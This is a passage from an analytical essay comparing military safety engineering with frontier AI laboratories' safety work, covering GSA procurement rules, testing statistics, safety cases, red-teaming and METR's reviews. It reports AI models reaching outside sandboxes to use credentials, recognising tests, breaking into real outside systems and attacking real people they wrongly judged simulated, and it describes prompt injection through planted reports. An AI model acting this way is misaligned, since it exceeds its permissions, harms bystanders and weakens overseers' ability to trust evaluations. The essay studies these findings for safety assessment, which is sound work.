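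The same draft required vendors to tell the government when a change "decreases safety guardrails or behavioral constraints impacting lawful usage". This is compatible with its ban on some guardrails, because a buyer who wants to choose its own guardrails needs to know which ones it has. The requirement's weakness is that vendors had seven days to report a change after identifying it. A convoy planner could run for a week without one of its checks before anyone in government knew about the change or accepted the risk.

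GSA published a revised draft on 17 June. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) compares it with the first. The new title referred to safeguarding "data within" language model systems, which described the contents better. The revision dropped the lawful-purpose licence and the ban on refusals. Only the neutrality rules became stricter. The first draft required vendors to make "commercial efforts" to ensure that a model followed the government's "unbiased AI principles", while the revision required them to ensure it.

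At the end of September, GSA issued the clause as a class deviation, which lets an agency depart from its own regulations before formal rulemaking. Contracting officers could use it immediately, and it took effect on 19 October. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports the main changes:

| Term | First draft (February) | Revised draft (June) | Issued text (October) |
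|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted government use | Any lawful government purpose | The purposes and scope of the contract | No return to "any lawful purpose" reported |
| Refusals based on vendor policy | Banned | Ban removed | No return of the ban reported |
| Accuracy and neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to ensure the unbiased AI principles | Vendor must ensure them | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy, objectivity and admitting uncertainty |
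| Notice of weaker guardrails | Within seven days of identifying the change | Seven days, or as soon as practicable if unplanned | Within seven days, for material changes |
| Government testing, including for safety | Allowed at any time | Kept | Kept |
| Suspending use | Until the vendor fixes performance problems | Same | At any time |

GSA's final clause keeps the duty to report weaker guardrails but apparently no longer targets vendors' refusals. It still overrides vendors' conflicting policies and terms of service, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. A vendor therefore cannot use its terms of service to escape the rules on data or testing. But without the lawful-purpose licence, the clause is much less likely to conflict with a usage policy that forbids, say, mass surveillance. GSA has in effect abandoned a position that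 the Pentagon still holds.

The broader right to suspend a model could help safety, because an agency that notices strange behaviour can now stop using the model without first settling what caused it.

### Who answers for someone else's model

GSA received more than 75 comments on the June draft. Many companies complained that the clause made them responsible for things they did not control. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, whose platform runs other companies' models, called it "irrational" to hold a platform provider responsible for everything a third party's model does. Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw the rule. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an industry group, said that contractors cannot guarantee the neutrality of models they merely operate.

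Nvidia had the opposite worry, that developers who publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, might inherit obligations under contracts they did not know about. PSC, a contractors' association, also called these obligations unworkable, though it welcomed the narrower government licence (PSC, 2026).

GSA conceded much of this. The issued clause passes duties down only to subcontractors that handle government data, and the main contractor must use "best efforts" to vet them. The companies' objection was fair, because a contractor cannot promise how another company's model will behave in every case. But Palantir had also said, after the Minab strike, that it was not responsible for the data underlying its targeting platform. If a platform's owner is responsible for neither the data nor the model, a government program has to analyse the hazards of the combination, not just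 vet each supplier separately.

Different critics objected to the neutrality rules. In *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026), Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar at George Washington University, welcomes the removal of most references to "unbiased AI principles" and calls the requirement unworkable "both technically and contractually". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing for bias but objects that nobody knows what "unsolicited ideological content" means. The government can still test for such content. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks an official could still use the accuracy rule to pressure a vendor, though less easily than before. A GSA spokesperson replied that the agency had worked closely with commenters and clarified the definitions.

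Baker Botts had also objected to secret benchmarks, because a vendor could lose business over a test it had never seen. The government can reasonably answer that vendors can train their models to pass a published test. The June draft offered a sensible compromise by requiring GSA to reveal its benchmarks if the agency cited bias as grounds for acting against a vendor.

Safety engineers took little part in this public argument, which mostly involved lawyers, companies and civil-liberties groups. An engineer would probably have asked what the government means by testing a model for "safety", since the clause lists the word beside bias and truthfulness without naming a hazard. The contracting officer could require the convoy-planning software to return no route when its mine reports are more than six hours old. The government would then have ordered the refusal, and software that produced a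 route anyway would be unreliable.

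## Can a general-purpose model be called safe before its use is fixed?

GSA's clause allows testing a model for "safety". Most safety engineers would first want to know whether the model will plan convoys or draft press releases, who will act on its answers, and what happens when one is wrong. Laboratories think they can establish quite a lot about a model's safety before anyone answers those questions, so the two groups disagree about facts as well as about what "safety" means.

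McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, call the laboratories' work "upstream" safety and the engineers' work "downstream". Their example is a humanoid robot. In a care home it has to touch frail people who move unpredictably, so engineers limit its force. In a factory the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff, and the most important protection may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they go near it. Certifying the robot without considering where it will be used would therefore do little to show that it is safe in either place.

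As a compromise, the car industry's standard ISO 26262 lets a supplier analyse a part separately from any particular car, as a "safety element out of context". One of the three researchers advised on an electric motor analysed this way. A manufacturer might install one motor per wheel, two at the front and one on the rear axle, or motors at the rear only. Analysing all these arrangements was harder than analysing one real car, and a language model can be deployed in far more ways than a motor.

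### The charge that laboratories weakened the thresholds

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute make a harsher argument in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. In their account, a society first decides how much risk it will tolerate from a technology, and engineers then show that the technology stays within that limit. They rely on Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer who later pioneered risk analysis. Starr proposed that nuclear power should cause at most about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept in everyday life. He thought a technologist's job in a democracy ends with measuring the risk.

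Khlaaf and West accuse the laboratories of taking over the job of deciding how much risk is acceptable. Starr gave a number of deaths, but the laboratories promise that a model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe" without defining the term or saying what probability of one would be unacceptable. Khlaaf and West say that the laboratories and their allies then use a race with China to justify rapid military adoption. They cite, among others, a 2025 article that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, co-wrote. They find this justification ironic because Starr's generation set its risk thresholds during an actual arms race. In a separate post, the AI Now Institute writes that defence systems "cannot be effectively evaluated in the abstract" and argues for a moratorium on military AI until developers produce enough evidence.

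Khlaaf and West are right that numbers are missing, since none of the three frameworks compared earlier specifies how often a system may kill someone by accident. But "replaced" is too strong, because MIL-STD-882E still applies to Pentagon programs and no laboratory can waive it. In 2026, much of the pressure to lower safety standards has come from the buyer, the Pentagon, which wants new models in use within 30 days, while Anthropic argued that its models were not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. Khlaaf and West anticipated part of this when they criticised the Pentagon's Task Force Lima, which was supposed to work out how to evaluate language models for defence, for testing general capabilities and then giving way to an office for "rapid user-centric experimentation".

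They also reject average human performance as a threshold, arguing that AI fails in unpredictable ways that people don't. This seems too strict for the convoy planner. The army will send the trucks anyway, so if officers pick a mined road once in 2,000 trips, a model that did so once in 5,000 would save lives overall.

### Dangers that come with the model

Laboratories can reasonably reply that some dangers are present in every use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as able to help people make known chemical or biological weapons, though not new ones. Anyone who builds a convoy planner or a homework tutor on that model gets the same ability. A convoy contractor would probably not think of nerve agents when listing hazards, and has no chemists to test whether the model can help make them. If a thousand customers each had to do this work, most would do it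 badly, so it makes sense for the laboratory to do it once.

McDermid and colleagues suggest treating such dangers as "particular risks", a category engineers use for failures whose effects spread far beyond the part that failed. The standard example is a jet engine that bursts and cuts the aircraft's power, hydraulic and fuel lines.

The best-known criticism of the laboratories' position is *AI safety is not a model property*, a 2024 AI Snake Oil essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They point out that a phishing email, which tricks people into opening a malicious link, is itself an ordinary email. The malicious content is on the linked page, which the model has no access to. To guarantee that a model never helps a phisher, its developer would have to make it refuse to write emails.

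They said much the same about biological weapons. The information was already on the internet, they argued, and the hard parts were getting materials, growing cells and spreading the result. They also argued that a model would have to refuse all bioengineering requests to be sure of not helping. The first argument now looks weaker than the second, since Anthropic applies expanded biological safeguards because of what its models can do. The second is still plausible because a model still cannot determine who is asking or why.

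Narayanan and Kapoor do allow exceptions, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material, which is harmful whoever asks for it. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to them, says only that it sometimes makes sense to intervene in the model and sometimes in the system around it, so the two sides disagree less than their titles suggest.

Anthropic's own products suggest that the size of the risk from a model depends on who can use it and how, even though the dangerous ability comes with the model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and anyone can use it, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. If safety depended on the model alone, the two would be equally safe and there would be no reason to require an application.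 Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* adds that the risk is much lower when users can receive only specific outputs, such as a software patch, than when they have direct access.

A laboratory can therefore sometimes show that a model is too dangerous for general release before it has any customers. It might also show that a model lacks the knowledge to help with weapons, which would be true wherever it was installed. Neither finding shows that the model can safely guide a convoy past a minefield. The lack of knowledge might even make it less safe for that task, since a model with too little knowledge to help make a nerve agent may also have too little to detect that two mine reports conflict.

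*Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe* holds that without an agreed standard, ideally for a specific application, checking a model's safety is "meaningless". A reader objected that a metal rod in a car is just as safe whether or not a standard for rods exists. That is true, but a buyer deciding whether to install the rod needs some reason to think it will hold.

### How far clean trials go

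Testing could supply a reason, and the 3/*n* rule used earlier shows how much it can establish. Suppose a model fails with probability *p* on each of *n* independent trials. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance is 5%. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

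A thousand trials without a failure therefore support only the claim that the failure rate is below 0.3%. That is a poor result for the convoy planner, because at 0.3% per trip, a mishap that could kill is a High risk under MIL-STD-882E. A driver who made 100 trips a year at that rate would have about a 26% chance of being on a mined road at least once.

The table shows how many clean trials different thresholds would need. The figures for the IEC 61508 levels come from Khlaaf and West.

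| Threshold | Failure rate | Clean trials for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508, level 1 (lowest) | Below 10% of the times the equipment has to act | About 30 |
| IEC 61508, level 4 (highest) | Below 0.01% of the times the equipment has to act | About 30,000 |
| MIL-STD-882E, top of Remote | 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 |
| MIL-STD-882E, Improbable | Below 1 in a million | About 3 million |
| Civil airliners, catastrophic failure | About 1 in a billion per flight hour | About 3 billion hours |

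Level 4 looks surprisingly easy to meet because an emergency shutdown system may have to act only once in several years, whereas an aircraft's controls have to work every second. These thresholds cannot be compared until someone specifies how often the equipment has to work, which supports the engineers' position.

Passing such a test is also harder than it looks from the table. A model with a true failure rate of one in two million, half the Improbable threshold, would still have about a 78% chance of failing at least once in three million trials. After one failure, the army would need about 4.7 million trials in total to support the same claim.

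Three billion flight hours is about 340,000 years, so no manufacturer has tested an airliner for that long. Manufacturers meet the one-in-a-billion standard by designing the aircraft so that it fails only if several independent parts fail together, and by gathering evidence about each part. It would be unfair to ask a laboratory to meet that standard by testing alone. But the manufacturers' method requires knowing what the parts are and what they do in the aircraft, and a laboratory doesn't know what systems its general-purpose model will be part of.

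McDermid and colleagues compare these thresholds with the success rates of jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. They suggest that the gap between jailbreak rates in the tens of percent and a threshold of one in a million may be smaller than it seems, depending on the use. A filter that failed against 20% of attacks would not meet even the level 1 threshold. It might still be good enough on a closed network whose only users are six convoy planners vetted by the army. On the public internet, someone who made ten independent attempts would have about an 89% chance of getting through at least once.

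### When the trials are unlike the work

The 3/*n* bound holds only for problems like those in the test. Suppose the convoy planner never fails on ordinary requests but picks a mined road in 20% of cases where mine reports conflict, and that reports conflict for one trip in 100. If the testers use only ordinary requests, the planner could pass three million trials, which would give a bound of one failure in a million. In service it would fail about once in 500 trips, which is 2,000 times the bound. More tests of the same kind would make the army more confident in the planner without revealing these failures.

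The trials may not be independent either. If testers write 1,000 problems from only 20 maps, and the planner's success depends mainly on the map, they effectively have 20 trials, and the bound is about 14%.

Unlike brakes and valves, language models may recognise when they are being tested, which makes their safety harder to assess. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 found signs in 43% of transcripts that the model was treating the situation as a test and letting this shape a real choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema criticises Anthropic for saying little about how much this changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Until someone measures that effect, a clean test result shows only how the model behaves when it may think it is being tested.

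### What 3.1% means

In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside its sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios in a deliberately weakened test setting (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). A sandbox is an isolated computing environment that limits what a model can reach. The rate was 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5, released in June.

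*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O’Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes an Anthropic test in which each scenario gives the model a routine job in a flawed sandbox and puts something outside that would help finish it. Because the testers included this temptation every time, it would be a mistake to look up the 3.1% result in a risk matrix and record it as "Probable". A Chinese news article, *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), reports that the models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic builds into its products. It also relays Anthropic's warning that the results are not probabilities of harm in real use.

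The rate in service would be the test figure multiplied by how often the opportunity arises. If one real job in 10,000 has a gap in the sandbox and something useful beyond it, the test figure of 3.1% becomes about three in a million jobs. For the same model on a badly configured military network, where one job in ten is like that, it becomes about three in a thousand.

Test results also depend on what the testers count. In Siren, recent models reached outside the sandbox in 21% to 32% of scenarios, but used what they found without a reasonable justification in only 0.6% to 1.6%. Either measure could be quoted as the "escape rate".

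When Anthropic monitored Mythos 5.1 doing actual work, it found certain unwanted actions, mostly shortcuts to finish the user's task, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. A completion is a single response, and a long job may need 500 of them. If the rate were exactly 0.01% and completions were independent, about 5% of such jobs would include at least one of these actions.

A failure rate also depends on whether monitors find the failures and on what the count is divided by. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real outside systems during tests. The search found three cases but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth, so Anthropic widened it to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Three in 141,000 is one in 47,000,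 and four in 481 million is one in 120 million. Neither is much use as a failure rate, because most of the extra transcripts showed no sign of internet access.

The 3.1% figure still shows that Mythos 5.2 sometimes goes around restrictions, so an engineer should add this behaviour to the hazard list of any system where the model can run commands. It also allows a fair comparison between versions tested on the same scenarios, and a fall from 39% to 3.1% is a large improvement.

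Bad test results deserve more weight than good ones, even if the model suspected a test, because a planning model that mistakes a real minefield for a simulated one is still dangerous. During a British government test in July 2026, Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often decided, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. They recommend that testers treat such behaviour as important evidence whatever the model believes about its surroundings.

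### When the model changes

Test results apply only to the version tested, and versions are soon replaced. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 is dated 9 June. Mythos 5.1 followed 84 days later, on 1 September, and Mythos 5.2 came 69 days after that, on 9 November. An army that wanted to run three million convoy trials would probably never finish testing one version before the next was released.

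Updates don't reliably make models safer, so an older version's results may not hold for a newer one. Opus 5.5 did better than Opus 5 in long conversations about biological weapons, but worse in those about surveillance and influence operations. Old results can also make a newer version look less safe than it is, as the figures for Mythos 5 would for Mythos 5.2.

Suppose one update in 20 introduces a fault that sends one convoy in 1,000 onto a mined road. Before any new tests, this adds an average risk of five in 100,000 per trip, which is 50 times the Improbable threshold, however good the evidence on the previous version was. If the army runs 3,000 trials of the new version without a failure, the added risk falls to about 2.6 in a million. Retesting is therefore well worth doing and takes far fewer than three million trials, provided that the tests would trigger the fault and somebody knows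 roughly how often updates introduce faults. Laboratories are best placed to know how often that happens, and buyers should ask them.

McDermid and colleagues point out that traditional safety engineering focuses more on the decision to put a system into service than on later updates. That suits a bridge but not a model that changes every ten weeks. Laboratories also rely on past evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues partly from experience with earlier models that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in current ones, and lists the possibility of sudden change with scale as a limitation.

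A military customer can avoid the problem by keeping one version for years, but it would also keep that version's faults. An army that settled on Mythos 5 in June, for example, would have missed the improvement made by November.

### Evidence that would settle it

To test the convoy planner, the army could have a fixed version of the model plan routes alongside its officers, without acting on the model's routes, and later compare both sets of routes with where the mines turned out to be. It would need about 6,000 trips without an error by the model to show that the model is no worse than officers who err once in 2,000. At 1,000 convoys a year, that would take six years, so the army would also have to test the model on past convoys, giving it only the reports available on the day. An engineer would claim the result only for that region and that kind of war.

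Whether anyone can call a model safe in general is a harder question, but data could still answer it. Researchers would need accident records from many systems built on several models. If the models that did best in laboratory tests also had fewer accidents wherever customers installed them, "a safer model" would mean something before anyone had chosen a use. If accident rates varied much more between systems than between models, the engineers would be right that the phrase is incomplete.

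In Siren, without extra protection, Mythos 5 used outside resources unjustifiably in 25.8% of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 did so in at most 1.6%. 杨 reports that the rate for Mythos 5 fell to 0.1% when Anthropic added clear instructions about the sandbox, a tool for reporting gaps and a check on each command. On this one hazard, these measures reduced the older model's rate more than two rounds of upgrades did. The same measures brought the rate to zero for five other models, though even zero cases in 1,700 independent scenarios would support only the claim that the true rate is below about 0.18%.

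Nobody has published comparable figures for accidents in service. The laboratories have the usage logs and the armed forces have the accident reports. Neither set of records is much use for compiling such figures without the other, or without a record of which model version was running.

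## Do shared methods such as safety cases and red-teaming do the same work?

The army's program manager and the laboratory that trained the convoy planner's model would both list some kind of hazard analysis, red-teaming, incident reporting and outside review as safety work, and in many cases something like a safety case. But the people doing this work in the two places are often looking for different failures.

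| Method | Where it came from | In a defence program | In a laboratory | Same activity? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | Aircraft and missile programs | Engineers search one system for conditions that could lead to an accident | Experts work out how a model could contribute to a disaster | Partly; laboratories cover fewer harms, with looser methods |
| Safety case | British nuclear industry | A supplier argues that a system is safe for one use in one setting | A company argues that a model's catastrophic risk is low | Similar form, different claim |
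| Red-teaming | Cold War war games | Testers play an enemy who wants the mission to fail | Testers try to make the model misbehave | Often, but they count different things as success |
| Incident reporting | Crash investigation | Investigators start from a death, injury or loss | Staff search records for unwanted behaviour | Only partly |
| Independent review | Safety boards and audit | A board examines the program because the rules require it | The company invites reviewers | Least alike |

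### Finding the hazards

The other methods all depend on somebody having thought of the danger. Laboratories look for dangers through threat modelling, but *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) found that their frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasting without describing a systematic way of finding hazards. Experts can find many hazards this way, but nobody can tell from their list which ones they missed.

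Mylius proposes using STPA (Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis), Leveson's method of examining each command in a system for ways it could cause harm. Before looking at individual commands, analysts decide which losses are unacceptable and draw a diagram of who gives commands to whom and what information comes back. The officer's approval of a convoy route, for example, could go wrong in four ways:

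- The officer approves nothing, and the trucks wait on an exposed road.
- The officer approves a route that crosses mines.
- The officer approves a route just before the morning's mine reports arrive.
- The approval stays in force too long, and drivers use Monday's route on Thursday.

Testing the model would never reveal the last problem, because the route was correct on Monday.

Mylius tried STPA on a published scenario about containing a model that its developer does not trust. He concludes that it can identify causes that less structured methods may miss, and recommends it as a check on capability thresholds and model evaluations, not a replacement for them. He is right to say only that they "may" miss them, because a list of causes from one method does not prove that a good workshop would have missed them. A better test would be to give the same system to two teams, only one of them using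 STPA, and compare their lists with what later went wrong.

Google has come closer to that. In a pilot study that Mylius cites, two engineers working part-time for five months applied STPA to the reliability of a Google service. They found defects whose early discovery "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". That is a good result for less than one engineer-year of work, although it is easier to judge in hindsight what would have prevented an incident.

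Mylius also suggests that language models could do much of the analysis, which would make it cheaper. A laboratory that did this would still need people to look for hazards the model missed.

### The top of a safety case for the convoy

Of the shared methods, the safety case has spread furthest between defence and frontier AI. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for frontier AI, dates their formal introduction to 1965, in the British nuclear industry. It also notes that frontier AI fits the usual definition of a safety-critical system only in some deployments. The convoy is clearly one of those deployments, and British rules would require a safety case for it.

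The top claim could be that using the planner for supply convoys in one named district exposes drivers to a risk that is tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. Besides the six-hour limit on mine reports and the officer's check of every route, the context would fix the version of the model, the contractor's standing instructions to it, the types of truck and the roads that engineers have surveyed. The claim would then rest on about six sub-claims:

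| Sub-claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Analysts have found the hazards that matter | The hazard log, an STPA study, and reasons why officers rejected routes in trials |
| The planner seldom proposes a mined road | Trials on past convoys, using only the reports available on the day |
| A separate program blocks routes through reported minefields | Code review, and tests against every minefield on record |
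| The officer catches many of the remaining errors | Timed exercises in which testers insert bad routes |
| The planner does not hide conflicts between reports | The laboratory's tests for concealment, and comparisons of the planner's explanations with the original reports |
| Somebody will notice if any of this stops being true | Control over updates, reports of near misses, and retesting |

Suppose the planner proposes a mined road once in 1,000 trips. The blocking program catches 90% of these routes, and the officer catches half of the rest. About one convoy in 20,000 would then drive onto a mined road, compared with one in 2,000 when officers plan by hand. But if the officer's map uses the same mine reports as the program, the officer may catch nothing that the program missed, which would raise the rate to one in 10,000. The argument would therefore need evidence that the two checks are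 independent, which a list of test results could easily omit.

Writing the argument out also shows how small doubts about the sub-claims can add up to a weak safety case. If a regulator is 95% sure of each of the six sub-claims, and her doubts about them are unrelated, she can be only about 74% sure of the top claim, which needs all six to be true.

### The top of the laboratory's case

Researchers who want safety cases for frontier AI have borrowed the British definition but changed what the case has to show. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) cites Defence Standard 00-56 and, like the standard, ties the safety case to a given application in a given environment. But the developer has to show that the probability of catastrophic outcomes is below an acceptable threshold, rather than that the system is safe.

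No frontier company had published such a case when that paper appeared in January 2025. That October, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues argued in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that the company's deployed models posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of contributing to a catastrophe through misaligned actions. They described the report as practice for future obligations.

The August 2026 Risk Report goes much further. Its section on misalignment in high-stakes settings is recognisably the top of a safety case, although Anthropic does not give it that title. The overall conclusion is that the risk is low. In plainer words than Anthropic's, the eight claims beneath it are:

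1. The models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly.
2. Misalignment that Anthropic knows about can be expected to do little harm.
3. Severe misalignment that Anthropic has missed, and that affects a model's behaviour generally, is very unlikely.
4. Severe misalignment that appears only in certain contexts can also be expected to do little harm.
5. Safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment.
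6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent one from hidden, general misalignment.
7. Anthropic has considered the threats well enough.
8. The risk that somebody deliberately made a model misaligned is low.

Four kinds of evidence support the third claim: experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad results, a review of how Anthropic trained these models, and tests of the models themselves.

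The third and sixth claims work like successive barriers. Suppose, for illustration, that "very unlikely" means 2% and "somewhat likely" means 60%. The chance that a model both has hidden, general misalignment and has safeguards that would fail to prevent a catastrophe is then 2% × 40%, or 0.8%. The chance of a catastrophe would be lower, because the model might never attempt one. But an engineer who entered 0.8% in the example matrix of MIL-STD-882E would get a High risk, so a "low" risk of catastrophe in Anthropic's report does not mean the same thing as a Low risk in the Pentagon's standard.

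This argument barely covers the convoy. Customers' use of the models comes under one part of the fifth claim, which is that catastrophic harm is less likely from external use than from Anthropic's own internal use. That may well be right, but it doesn't help a driver, because one truck hitting a mine is not a catastrophe in Anthropic's sense.

Mylius's criticism threatens the seventh claim most. If Anthropic has missed an important threat, the arguments for the other claims may all be sound and still not address it. The section on the seventh claim is about two pages long.

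### Which evidence could cross over

A contractor could use some of the laboratory's evidence directly. Any misalignment Anthropic has found belongs in the convoy's hazard log. Tests for concealment would support the sub-claim that the planner does not hide conflicting reports, provided the contractor uses the version of the model that was tested. The contractor's standing instructions could still undermine the result. For example, a model that readily expresses uncertainty in the laboratory might stop doing so if the contractor instructs it to give one confident answer.

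A laboratory's evidence about security may not apply to a military deployment at all. Anthropic can describe how it protects a model's weights on its own computers, but an army that runs a copy on a classified network needs its own evidence that the copy is secure. For a convoy planner built on the model, biological safeguards matter only if a soldier might misuse the planner.

The army would also have useful evidence for the laboratory. If officers found that the planner had invented a mine report to justify a route, Anthropic would want to reconsider its claims about known misalignment. It would need the full prompt and response to work out what had happened, but the officers' records might be classified. The army's route-accuracy trials would be much less useful to Anthropic, since a model can be excellent at finding roads and still be misaligned. The review of the blocking program's code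 would not help Anthropic.

A defence safety case cannot reuse the top claim of a frontier laboratory's safety case, or vice versa. A contractor who wrote "Anthropic rates the risk as low" in the convoy's safety case would be citing a conclusion about a different harm.

### Paper safety

People often write safety cases to justify a decision they have already made. The best-known example is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British reconnaissance aircraft. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Helmand province in Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. According to Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a hot pipe ignited leaking fuel. He had led the independent inquiry into the loss, which reported in *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

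RAF Nimrod XV230 had a safety case that took four years to produce, according to Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’*. Haddon-Cave called it "a lamentable job from start to finish", as quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. He concluded that a competently prepared safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft. The people involved treated the safety case as paperwork because they assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after 30 years of flying.

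Thirty years of flying is some evidence of safety, but not much. Even if the fleet had never had such a fire, the 3/*n* rule would show only that fires happened less often than about once in ten years. There had also been earlier incidents, which Risktec notes should have served as warnings.

Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases", so that authors would not start from the conclusion that the system was safe. He wanted them to be short, easy to understand, proportionate to the danger, and written by people who knew the aircraft rather than by consultants. The ministry set up the Military Aviation Authority in 2010, partly to separate the regulator from the people who buy and fly aircraft. British suppliers must now also look for evidence against their own safety cases.

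Anthropic's report already meets some of these recommendations. Its title refers to risk, and people who know the models wrote it. But it is not short. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by a security blogger, puts it at 186 pages. The report's argument from experience with earlier models also resembles "safe anyway". That argument is only one of four kinds of evidence for the claim it supports, but a reviewer should ask how much confidence would remain without it.

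The same commentary describes a more direct parallel. Anthropic disclosed that for eleven months it had overlooked a gap in its classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous requests. It then raised its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons for the earlier period. Anyone who relied on the original rating was counting on a safeguard that was partly missing. The important difference is that Anthropic found the gap before a disaster and changed the rating, which is what a safety case is supposed to make people do. Even so, the gap went unnoticed for longer than a model usually remains Anthropic's latest.

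### Attackers and accidents

The term "red team" comes from Cold War war games, in which one team played the Soviet side. A military red team still plays an enemy with a mission. It might attack the convoy planner by planting a false mine report that steers the trucks into an ambush, or by planting so many false reports that the planner can find no route. The attack succeeds if the supplies do not arrive, even if the model behaved as its developer intended.

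A laboratory's red team succeeds when the model does something that its developer forbids. Its members often talk to the model directly, as a malicious user would. An enemy outside the army's network cannot do that, but can plant text for the model to read, such as a mine report containing hidden instructions. Laboratories also test for this kind of attack, called prompt injection. The laboratory's collection of such attacks would therefore be directly useful to the army, probably more than its overall safety scores.

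Like Anthropic's sandbox tests, neither kind of red team measures how often a system will fail in ordinary use, because attackers choose the cases most likely to cause trouble. But each successful attack on the planner reveals a vulnerability, which the red team can test again after engineers try to fix it.

Incident reporting differs more, because the two sides begin with different events. Military investigators usually start with a death, an injury or a damaged vehicle and work backwards to the causes. The US military runs safety investigations separately from disciplinary ones, and can promise witnesses that it will not use their statements to punish them. This encourages people to admit mistakes.

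Laboratories often have to search for incidents that nobody outside has noticed. One of the four break-ins that Anthropic has disclosed happened in January 2026, but Anthropic found it only in August, while collecting records to share with METR. All four involved tests from the same outside partner. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given it a real connection.

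Anthropic's published "alignment assessment" of these incidents concentrates on why the model acted as it did. A safety engineer would be at least as interested in how somebody misconfigured the connection, why nobody checked it, and why the same partner's tests produced all four incidents. An investigation that left out either the model's behaviour or the connection would miss a cause.

The laboratories have no obvious equivalent of the military's protected testimony, and their reports can bring political trouble. In September, METR's president, Chris Painter, testified at a Senate hearing called "Rogue AI". *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026) covers, among other subjects, the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hearings like this are a proper part of public oversight, but they also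 give a company a reason to search its records less thoroughly.

### What METR could see

METR's October review of Anthropic's Risk Report is a good test of independent assessment because the reviewers agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but rejected much of its argument. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes worked only from the internal version of the report and call their review "relatively lightweight" (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). Anthropic could have blocked publication or redacted any part of the review, but it redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments.

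Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July, but they thought this was mainly because the models had limited abilities, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would think.

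Safety that depends on a model's limits weakens as models become more capable. Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 by the time the review appeared.

METR had reached similar verdicts before. In May, METR (2026) agreed that an earlier group of models posed very little risk of a catastrophe from automated research, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion only because of evidence that emerged later, including its own tests. When METR (2026) reviewed a separate report on sabotage in March, its main doubt was that models may recognise alignment tests.

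Under the British system, the safety argument is part of what the supplier has to deliver, so a regulator can send back a bad argument even if the aircraft is probably safe. METR can only publish its opinion, and most people will remember that it agreed with the conclusion.

The comparison with an American weapon safety board is also unflattering, though not in every respect:

| | Weapon safety board | METR's October review |
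|---|---|---|
| Why it happens | A Pentagon instruction requires it | Anthropic agreed to it |
| What reviewers work from | A data package on a particular weapon | Anthropic's internal Risk Report |
| Timing | Before the military fields the weapon | About three months after the date of the risk rating |
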